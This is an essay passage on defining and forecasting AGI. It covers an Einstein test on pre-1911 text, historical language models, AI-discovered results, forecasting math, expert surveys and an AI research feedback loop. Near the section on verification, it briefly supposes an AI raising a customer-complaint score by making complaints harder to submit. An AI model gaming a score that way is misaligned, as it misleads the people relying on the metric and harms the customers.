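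3. **Train a new model.** Existing models have read about relativity, and nobody knows how to make them forget it reliably. The later training that turns a text predictor into something that follows instructions also has to exclude modern knowledge.
4. **Prompt it.** Einstein worked on gravity for eight years, so the system should have plenty of time. It should also be able to ask for any experiment that was possible then, with people supplying the results.
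5. **Judge the answer.** The system submits one theory with its derivation and predictions. Physicists check whether it is equivalent to Einstein's, and whether it gives the right figures for Mercury and for starlight near the Sun. Checking the figures would also give credit to a different theory that worked equally well.

The prompt largely determines which kind of achievement the test measures.

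| What the prompt supplies | What the AI still has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's principles and the mathematics of curved space | Find equations that satisfy them | Solving a stated problem |
| The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity | Find both the principles and the equations | Forming a theory to answer someone else's question |
| The texts and a request to improve physics | Recognise that gravity needs a new theory, then form one | Forming a theory and choosing the question |

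With the first prompt, the AI would do roughly what Zahavy already thinks is possible. Even this would be impressive, since Einstein took two years to recover from the mistake of 1913. But the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations in 1915, so someone other than Einstein could take on that part of the work.

### Whether enough old text exists

Researchers have already trained several models only on historical text, but the largest one with a published description is unsuitable for the 1911 test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1931, and physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then. They suggest later targets instead, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.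 This would be a good test of theory formation because Turing had to define computation before he could prove anything about it.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) came closer to Hassabis's date in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the tokens come from a collection of Harvard Library books, and only 0.13% come from the scientific papers of the Royal Society. The library books include science too, but Einstein and many of the physicists he was arguing with wrote their papers in German, so an English-only model would miss much of their discussion. Levine and colleagues also used mostly English text, because they could check it themselves, and they plan to add other languages.

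Luo and colleagues tested the historical models on ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice school science questions that is unrelated to ARC Prize's games. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
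| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, and TypewriterLM did barely better. If a system can't do school science, its failure to invent general relativity is no evidence about whether AI can form theories. A companion model, *GPT-1905*, would suit a test on Einstein's work of 1905, since its training text includes Max Planck's early work but stops just before special relativity. But it has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900 and was trained on only about 40 billion tokens.

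The comparison with Qwen3-4B is a little unfair because some of the questions assume modern knowledge. For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. This model did better than talkie, but removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the difference. The two models performed similarly at understanding language and working with numbers.

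Poor scans account for some of the remaining difference. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription errors probably do more damage to equations than to prose, since one wrong symbol can make an equation useless, while a reader can often guess a misspelt word.

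Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text. Unless researchers find a way for models to learn much more from the same text, even a perfectly run Einstein test would have to use a model far weaker than the best models of 2026.

The test also requires a system to write out its ideas, which models trained only on historical text are bad at. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models represent English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. The historical models did best when models were scored on the probability they assigned to the correct answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

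There is one small sign that a historical model can go beyond its texts. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The models succeeded only with one-line programs and slight changes to the examples. In one case, talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far from discovering relativity, but the old texts contained no computer code to copy, and larger models did slightly better.

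### How the answer can get in

A file may contain text newer than the date on its title page. A library may have recorded the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The larger version could give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Using a modern AI to improve the transcriptions can add to the problem, because it sometimes inserts modern facts.

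Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM and the other historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs, as expected, while a modern model's probabilities changed little across the period. This is a sensible check on the whole collection of texts, but an average over thousands of events wouldn't reveal a single page about curved space-time, which could be enough to spoil the test.

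Modern knowledge can also enter when researchers teach the model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this inevitably gave talkie some modern habits. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting only training answers whose words came from a particular old passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". Claude wrote some of the questions, but people reviewed them.

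In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, then ask existing models to solve them. Because this doesn't require training a new model, it can test the strongest systems. However, a model that has read thousands of explanations of relativity may recognise the disguised problem, just as a physicist would. Whoever writes the puzzle also decides which facts matter, and that may have been much of the original discovery.

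Prompts in the real Einstein test have the same weakness. An evaluator who mentions a man in a falling lift gives away Einstein's best idea. Even mentioning Mercury is a large hint, because a physicist in 1911 had many other unexplained observations to choose from. It would help if people who know physics but not the test's purpose wrote the prompts, although they would probably guess it.

Evaluators can also give the answer away by choosing among the AI's attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right equations, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If people who know general relativity pick out the right attempt, they have done the judging that Einstein had to do himself. So the system should have to choose which theory to submit.

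Choosing a famous success as the test creates a subtler bias. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory, but the less well-known problem of Uranus's orbit required only another planet. An AI that always rejected the accepted theory would seem brilliant if tested only on Mercury, but it would be wrong about Uranus. A good test would include both kinds of case without telling the system which was which. It would also include less famous problems, since one discovery is a very small sample.

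### What a pass or a failure would mean

If a system given clean texts and no hints proposed general relativity, it would be hard to deny that AI can form a deep theory. Hassabis also says that such a system would be an AGI, but this doesn't follow from his own definition, which requires artistic invention and consistency as well. A system could excel at physics and still be unable to write a decent song or plan a holiday. He may think that no narrow system could pass the test, but people once thought something similar about chess, which narrow systems went on to master.

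In *The Einstein Test*, the anonymous blogger novawritesforall objects that a pass wouldn't even show understanding. A lookup table that paired "pre-1911 physics" with Einstein's equations would pass, and nobody could tell from the answer how the system had reached it. But somebody would have to put the equations into the table, and the cut-off is supposed to prevent that. If the answer wasn't in the texts, the system must have worked it out somehow. Evaluators could learn more by asking it to apply the theory to a situation it hadn't considered.

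The blogger's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the test rewards a system for matching a theory people already recognise as great, while people often recognise real scientific revolutions only afterwards. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that evaluators use a recent discovery that isn't in a model's training data, and check whether the model starts to produce the right questions. This would work with the most capable models and wouldn't require old books. But suitable discoveries are hard to find, because few years produce anything comparable to relativity, and parts of a new idea often circulate before anyone publishes the whole.

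A failure would be much less informative than a pass, because the texts might be too few, the scans too poor or the model too small. Failing to produce general relativity by 1915 also doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, since every physicist alive in 1911 except Einstein failed to do so. To interpret a failure, evaluators would need to know how the same system did on easier discoveries of the period. If it made most of those but never a discovery that required new principles, that would support Zahavy's view.

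Shalyt and colleagues suggest another comparison, using artificial worlds whose hidden laws researchers invent. If AI could find simple theories in those worlds and rediscover old ones from before a cut-off, yet produced nothing comparable in present-day physics, the obstacle might be physics itself. The remaining theories may be too complicated, or people may be unable to test them.

### Recovering a law from data

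Several experiments already test for part of what Newton did, which was to infer the law behind the planets' motions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million planetary systems. They trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means perfect prediction).

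Next, the researchers tested whether the model had learned anything about gravity. They trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had something like Newton's law inside it, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the predicted forces. Over five samples of simulated galaxies, it found five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was

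F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula does not depend on the distance between the planet and the sun. When the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on how much of the orbit a model can see. Newton's laws give a planet's acceleration *a* from its position *x*. For a short time step Δt, the next position is therefore approximately

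x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

A model can predict the next position in an orbit from the last two if it can work out the acceleration, which requires working out the force. When the researchers gave a model only two positions at a time, it computed gravitational forces internally. When they gave it a long stretch of orbit, its method was closer to Kepler's and relied on the shape of the whole path.

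This is good evidence that the type of model Vafa and colleagues used can learn Newton's law. But the researchers knew that two positions would be enough because they already knew the law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) also relied on prior knowledge of physics. Its system found the formula for gravity from the real motions of the Sun, planets and moons, and estimated their masses, but the researchers had built in two of Newton's three laws of motion and the assumption that gravity works the same way in every direction.

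Other programs search directly for a formula. Deccan Herald reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and that their system recovered all 100. A neat formula was therefore certain to exist for each dataset. Finding it is closer to Kepler's work than to Newton's, since Newton also had to decide that force and mass were the quantities to look for.

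None of these experiments measures what a large language model of 2026 can do. The systems were small, and they learned from numbers, without books or written reasoning. A large language model would probably recognise planetary orbits at once and write down Newton's law from memory. Artificial worlds with unfamiliar laws would be a better test, provided the new laws weren't just Newton's with one number changed.

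### What AI has discovered so far

The most striking results that Shalyt and colleagues cite are in mathematics, where AI has answered famous open questions. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs can grow as points are added. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by combining techniques from two different fields of mathematics.

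Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that move points around using polynomials. The conjecture is roughly that if such a rule passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial rule can undo it. People couldn't see at first why the counterexample worked, but they later explained it in geometric terms, which allowed them to generalise it.

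Both results solve stated problems, since mathematicians had written down the conjectures decades earlier, but they are more than routine calculation. Solving a problem can require a new idea, and that idea may later grow into a theory, as Fable's construction might if people find more uses for it. But the people who explained the counterexample deserve part of the credit for recognising what was interesting about it.

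A physics result from February 2026 is nearer to a conjecture. It concerns scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. According to Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem, and OpenAI's model simplified their complicated expressions and found the general pattern. Researchers have already used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Anthropic considers the physics of the amplitude the main result and the neat formula a useful addition. The model started with worked examples and a clear target, much as Kepler started with a table of measurements.

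Nobody has reported an AI producing a new theory on the scale of relativity. Shalyt and colleagues mention Machina Mirabilis, an attempt to have an AI repeat such a discovery from old texts, but they leave the third category empty. They think current models lack the judgement that top scientists use to choose questions, because scientists rarely write it down and models have little of it to learn from. They also argue that training pushes models towards the consensus in a field, whereas Einstein pursued an unusual idea for years.

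The second explanation is less convincing for mathematics. Developers can train a model to find correct proofs even when the results contradict what most people expect, and a model that proves Erdős wrong is not deferring to authority. The explanation is more plausible for physics, where a bold theory may look worse than the old one for years and developers have no automatic way to check whether it deserves a reward. Einstein's 1913 equations for gravity were wrong, and a system that learned only from immediate results might have abandoned his approach.

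### Inventing a game or a style

In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis pointed out that AI can play Go at the level of a world champion and asked, "could a system invent Go?" In 2016 his company's program AlphaGo played Move 37, which went against centuries of expert opinion, but it was still trying to win a game that people had invented.

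Some qualities of a board game invented by an AI would be easy to test. Programs could play it against each other millions of times to check that skill matters and that moving first isn't too great an advantage. But Go is remarkable because its few rules have kept people interested for more than two thousand years. To test for this, evaluators could give a new game to some clubs and see whether members still played it five years later. This would be a reasonable start, though most games that passed would still fall short of Go.

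Founding a style of art is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of success. A new style has to differ from earlier work in more than surface details, and other people have to find it worth developing. Hassabis's choice of Mozart as an example is slightly odd, since Mozart mostly wrote in existing forms, such as the symphony and the opera, and became famous for how well he used them. Picasso fits better because he and Georges Braque developed Cubism, which many other painters took up.

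A cut-off test wouldn't work well here. An AI trained on paintings from before 1907 should pass if it produced Cubism, but also if it produced an equally good style that looked nothing like Cubism. Critics could judge whether the work was new, and audiences could say whether they liked it, without knowing that an AI had made it. Neither group could say whether it would matter to later artists. Judges in 1907 might well have failed Picasso for *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which he painted that year and which people now regard as a forerunner of Cubism. Some of his friends disliked it when they saw it in his studio, and he didn't show it to the public until 1916.

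The best evidence would be that artists who were free to ignore the AI's style chose to work in it and developed it further. This could take decades. Even then, the evidence might be unclear, because an AI can produce so many pictures so quickly that artists might copy its style simply because they see it everywhere.

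## How a definition turns into a date

### The latest of many dates

A forecaster who uses the software-engineering definition needs only one date, the date when AI can do that whole job. Under the full-breadth definition, AGI arrives only when AI gains the last human ability it lacks. Number the abilities from 1 to *n*, and let T₁ be the date when AI matches people in ability 1, T₂ the date for ability 2, and so on. The date of AGI is the latest of these:

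T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose AI becomes able to do software engineering in 2028, create a new style of painting in 2033 and form a new physical theory in 2041. AGI then arrives in 2028 under the software-engineering definition and in 2041 under the full-breadth definition. Neither date would change if AI could create a new style of painting five years sooner. If the full-breadth definition includes software engineering, its date can't be the earlier of the two, and the dates are the same only if no other required ability takes longer.

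End-to-end software engineering also requires several abilities, so its date is also the date when AI acquires the last of them, but the list is shorter than for the full range of human cognition. For example, an AI that writes perfect code but can't work out what a customer wants wouldn't meet this definition.

Nobody knows these dates, so forecasters work with probabilities. Suppose each of ten abilities has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, so that one arriving early doesn't make another more likely to, the chance that all ten arrive by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they always arrive together, it is 90%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every single ability but disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2035, because they make different assumptions about how closely the abilities are linked.

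The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some causes affect many abilities at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research goes well, in which case each ability has a 99% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 20% chance that it goes badly, in which case each has a 54% chance. Each ability's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90%, but the chance that all ten arrive by then is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰, or about 72%. If the abilities were independent, each would need a chance of nearly 97%, rather than 90%, to give the same result, so a forecast depends on how correlated the abilities are as well as on when each is likely to arrive.

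More computing power, a better training method, or AI that speeds up AI research could be a shared cause of this kind. Shared obstacles also make abilities arrive together, but later. For example, a long chip shortage would delay nearly all abilities.

The effect on the date can be large. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for each of the ten abilities is 2035, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of five years. If the abilities arrive together, there is a 50% chance of having all ten by 2035. If they are independent, a 50% chance of having all ten requires a 93.3% chance of having each one, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Each ability reaches 93.3% 1.5 standard deviations after 2035, in the middle of 2042. The full-breadth date is therefore seven and a half years later than the date for any one ability, although no ability is harder than the others.

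Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. If AI has a 90% chance of gaining each of 20 independent abilities, its chance of gaining them all is 12%. With 50 abilities, the chance is about half a percent. A forecaster could make AGI look almost impossible by splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and calculus, then splitting each of those again, even though a longer list doesn't make AI worse at mathematics. These pieces aren't independent, because an improvement in one usually helps the rest.

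Correlation matters less if one ability is much less likely to arrive than the others. If theory formation has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, for example, the chance of having all the abilities by then can't exceed 20%, however closely they are linked.

This estimate depends heavily on requiring all ten independent abilities. If the definition required any nine of them, the chance of meeting it by 2035 would rise from 35% to 74%, and if it required any eight, the chance would be 93%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, used a definition with this kind of allowance, requiring machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

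There is a little evidence about how closely abilities improve together. On Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part scale, seven abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not. One comparison of two models can't give a reliable correlation, but it makes full independence and simultaneous arrival both look unlikely.

### A higher bar on one trend

For software engineering, forecasters can estimate a date by extending a measured trend, such as METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every *D* months and the requirement rises from tasks of length L₁ to tasks of length L₂, the extra wait is

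D × log₂(L₂ / L₁)

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI can replace software engineers once it completes tasks that take a person a working month, and another sets the threshold at a working year. A year is 12 times as long, and log₂ 12 is about 3.6, so the stricter threshold requires about 3.6 more doublings in task length. That takes about 14 months at one doubling every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023, and about 25 months at one every seven months.

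Because the trend is exponential, even a large disagreement about what the job requires moves the date by only a year or two. For example, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one, which at the faster pace brings the date forward by only about six months.

Requiring higher reliability can delay the forecast date as much as requiring longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten, or 3.4 doublings. If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon would take another 13 months to reach 12 hours at the faster pace, or nearly two years at the slower one. These figures are approximate because the ratio differs between models and the measurements are rough.

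*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites trend extrapolations, which it calls tentative, that suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If "months" means three, a definition that requires year-long projects needs two more doublings in project length, which would move the date to early or autumn 2029, depending on the doubling time. The paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. A trend in average performance doesn't reveal such failures.

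All of this assumes a constant doubling time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports strong disagreement about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) increases. Forecasts can differ enormously as a result. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Then any number of doublings would fit within 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so AI would reach a horizon of any length within that time. At a steady four months per doubling, 40 months would bring only ten doublings.

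Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long the speed-up minus one takes to double, subtracting one because a speed-up of 1 means that AI has made no difference. If AI makes engineers twice as fast today, reaching a speed-up of 20 means growing from 1 to 19 on this measure, or about 4.2 doublings. They have also tried extending the trend in AI companies' revenue. A forecaster can compare the dates from several trends, and if the dates differ widely, at least one of the methods is wrong.

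### Abilities with no trend to extend

This method fails for theory formation. A trend needs a scale and several measurements above zero, and nobody has reported an AI forming even one theory comparable to general relativity.

Task length is a reasonable measure of difficulty for METR's tasks because skilled people can usually finish them if they have enough time, but most physicists could work on gravity for eight years, or for forty, without producing general relativity. Using the time horizon to predict when AI will produce such a theory is therefore unreliable. It would treat the eight years Einstein worked on gravity as the reason the problem was hard. Eight years is three doublings from one year, so at four months per doubling, the forecast would have AI produce its first great physical theory just a year after it could complete year-long software projects.

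A forecaster could instead use the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have never happened. Under this rule, the chance of a first success next year, after *n* years without one, is 1 / (n + 2). If the count starts in 1956, when artificial intelligence got its name at a Dartmouth College workshop, there have been 70 years without a great theory from AI, and the chance for next year is 1.4%. If it starts in 2023, when GPT-4 was released, there have been three such years, and the chance is 20%. The choice of starting year alone changes the answer by a factor of 14.

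Researchers might eventually establish a trend in theory formation by testing each new generation of models on the same set of past discoveries, ranging from easy to very hard. Until then, any date for theory formation is mostly a matter of judgement. So is the full-breadth date, because it depends on whichever ability arrives last, and theory formation is one of the abilities most likely to do so.

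### Why checkable work comes first

AI gains abilities at different times partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. This requires very many scores, so it works best when scoring is quick and cheap. A computer can test a piece of code in seconds. In mathematics, it can compare an answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line.

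Suppose a developer wants scores for a million attempts. If each check takes one second and 1,000 computers share the work, the scoring takes about 17 minutes. If each attempt is a new chemical compound that takes a week to make and test, a laboratory that can run 100 experiments at once needs 10,000 weeks, or 192 years. Hassabis made a similar point in Davos when he contrasted code with chemistry. A computer can quickly check some predictions in natural science against existing measurements, but this isn't much use for compounds nobody has made or theories nobody has tested. Judging a new style of art could take decades.

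In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory around the same distinction. They argue that whether machines take over work now depends on whether someone can measure it, however prestigious or complicated it is, whereas economists used to expect machines to take over only routine work. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which falls much less because it depends on people's time and on how long the results take to appear.

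Work falls into four kinds, depending on how much it costs to automate and to verify. Fixing a bug in well-tested code is cheap on both measures. A huge program that no person has read may be cheap to produce but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues consider this the dangerous case, because companies will be tempted to use the output anyway. Wiring a house may be hard to automate but easy to inspect, and founding a style of painting is probably hard both to automate and to verify. The theory also fits the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

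Catalini and colleagues focus mainly on people checking finished work, whereas reinforcement learning needs scores during training. The two often go together, since a test that a customer uses to check whether a program works can also supply a training score. But Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it can explain why some abilities would arrive later but can't establish how much later.

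Even within software engineering, some parts of the work are much easier to measure than others. Automated tests can score code but not the choice of what to build, so a forecaster who extends a trend in coding scores may predict too early a date for AI to do the whole job.

The boundary between measurable and unmeasurable work can also move. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to turn more of the world into data, which would bring more tasks within its reach. The bookkeeping firm with the slow billing page, for example, could record whether customers stop complaining after each change and use that as a score. That score would be slow and noisy, and an AI might learn to improve it by making complaints harder to submit. Developers can also have one AI score another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

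Slow verification also delays people's recognition of an ability. If an AI proposed a theory as good as general relativity tomorrow, physicists might need years to confirm it, as they did with Einstein's. Anyone forecasting theory formation should therefore say whether the date is for the theory or its confirmation.

### Whether training on checkable tasks helps with others

If training on code and mathematics made models better only at those subjects, AI would probably gain the other abilities much later. But some of what a model learns this way could be useful elsewhere. A model rewarded for correct proofs may learn to break a problem into parts, notice its own mistakes and abandon an approach that isn't working, which historians and lawyers also need to do.

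Some results are what one would expect if training in mathematics and code helped with other things. GPT-6 Astra did very well at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 in reasoning, reading and writing as well as in mathematics.

There are other explanations, though. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in size, data and much else besides its training on checkable tasks. The games also have definite goals, which makes them checkable, so a developer can train a model on similar ones. METR's newer tasks are evidence against broad transfer from coding, because models that were very good at code did badly at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

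A controlled experiment would separate these explanations better. Developers could take two copies of one model, train one further on only code and mathematics, and have experts compare their work without knowing which copy produced it. The tasks should have no automatic score, such as planning a research programme or editing a short story. If the extra training helped with most of the tasks, that would suggest abilities tend to develop together, and the estimated chance of having all ten in the earlier example would move from 35% towards 90%. If it helped only with tasks that resemble code, forecasters should treat the two groups of abilities more separately.

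### How the wording of a question moves the date

With no trend to extend, many people turn to expert opinion, but experts' answers depend heavily on the question asked. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the autumn 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

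Some respondents estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when there would be "full automation of labor", which means that unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

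The 50% date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reach 50% in 2047 and 2116. People often call these years medians, although neither is the middle answer in a list. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so the dates depend partly on the analysts' choices.

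Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. By the maximum formula, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks, yet respondents put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the two groups can't both be right.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, and they list several possibilities:

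- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents to the question about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their expectations.
- They may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
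- They may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, despite the instruction not to.

The assumption about disruption seems too small a difference to account for 69 years, unless respondents thought a long collapse of science was quite likely. They may have confused feasibility with adoption, which is more plausible than it looks. Sarma and colleagues, who study forecasts, describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, although its wording rules that out. Respondents filling in a long survey could have misread it the same way.

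Naming one of the last jobs to be automated may also have led respondents to do something like the maximum calculation. A person who has just thought of the hardest job will probably date full automation by that job, while someone who reads "every task" may picture typical tasks and date those. This would explain why the occupation date is so much later, but nobody seems to have tested it. AI Impacts could do so by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before they answer the task question.

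Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work, a category that includes software development, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. If those 91 respondents were right, software engineering could be among the last abilities AI acquires, and the two definitions of AGI would give nearly the same date. They may have been thinking of their own jobs, since the survey had just asked them about AI researchers. Progress in coding since 2023 makes their answer look much less likely, at least for the parts of the work that tests can check.

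Even with the same definition, the date depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each fixed year. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away when people gave years and 34 when they gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Their headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

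The peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, adds a third method. Respondents estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation, which is some reason to trust the occupation date less. But each projection covers only one area, and the date for all areas would be the latest of these, which could be much later than the median.

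The gap between tasks and occupations has persisted across surveys, so it is not an accident of one of them. It was already there in the 2016 survey, and it appears again in the newest one, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the new results. The table combines them with the earlier dates from the peer-reviewed paper.

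| Survey taken in | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In eight years, the date for every task moved 19 years closer, but in every survey the choice of question changed the date by much more. According to Portfolio, the researchers still can't explain the gap. They invited almost 20,000 people and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it samples from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect any AI developments in 2025 or 2026.

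*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 poll that used a less demanding standard. The news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. 22.3% said AGI already exists. Only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many fields. The sample is small and probably not representative, and comparing the results with the 2042 estimate is unfair because the poll came almost two years after it. But both percentages come from the same poll, so the passage of time can't explain the difference between them.

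None of these questions matches either definition of AGI. "Every task" includes physical work, which many versions of the full-breadth definition leave out. It also requires machines to be cheaper than people, which the full-breadth definition doesn't, and it compares machines with human workers, whereas Hassabis compares them with Einstein and Mozart. "Every occupation" is much broader than software engineering. The gap of 56 to 104 years therefore shows how much experts' dates depend on wording, and it doesn't measure the distance between the software-engineering and full-breadth definitions.

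The 2023 survey has a slightly closer comparison. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, about 19 years before their date for AI doing every task. But that is one project with a fairly clear goal, and a software engineer also has to keep the site running after launch.

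## Whether automated software engineering brings the other abilities soon after

People who forecast AGI from progress in coding usually expect AI that writes software to speed up AI research, which would then produce the abilities AI still lacks. If this self-improvement loop works well, many abilities will arrive at nearly the same time. The software-engineering and full-breadth definitions will then give similar dates for AGI, even though the second requires far more.

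### How the loop would work

Suppose researchers at an AI company think of 400 experiments a week that might improve its next model, such as changing the mix of code and prose in the training data. Each experiment needs its own program. The company's engineers can write only 40 programs a week, and its chips can run 100 experiments. If AI takes over the programming and works ten times as fast, all 400 programs are ready each week, but the number of experiments rises only from 40 to 100 because the chips can't run more.

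If one experiment in 20 reveals a better method, the company now finds five a week instead of two. It uses them to train a stronger model, which writes programs faster still, but the extra speed no longer helps because the chips are already busy all week. To keep the loop going, the new model has to help in another way, such as finding a way to run each experiment with less computing power or choosing experiments better. If better choices mean that three in 20 succeed instead of one, the same 100 experiments produce 15 better methods a week.

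The gains then have to spread beyond code. Some methods, such as a way of learning from fewer examples, would help with almost everything. The company could also have its automated engineers build training tasks for one occupation after another, though this works less well when nobody can score the results quickly.

Faster programming does little to speed up several other parts of the loop. Chip factories take years to build. If training a large model takes three months, the company can train at most four generations in a row each year. Testing whether a new compound stays stable for a year takes a year. Someone still has to choose which 100 of the 400 experiments to run. Companies can partly work around some of these limits, for instance by trying ideas on small models first.

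### The AI Futures Project's model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a quantitative model of this loop. Its main inputs are a leading AI company's computing power and human workforce, and how fast each will grow. The group runs many simulations with different settings. It acknowledges that only some of the settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

The simulations pass through five milestones.

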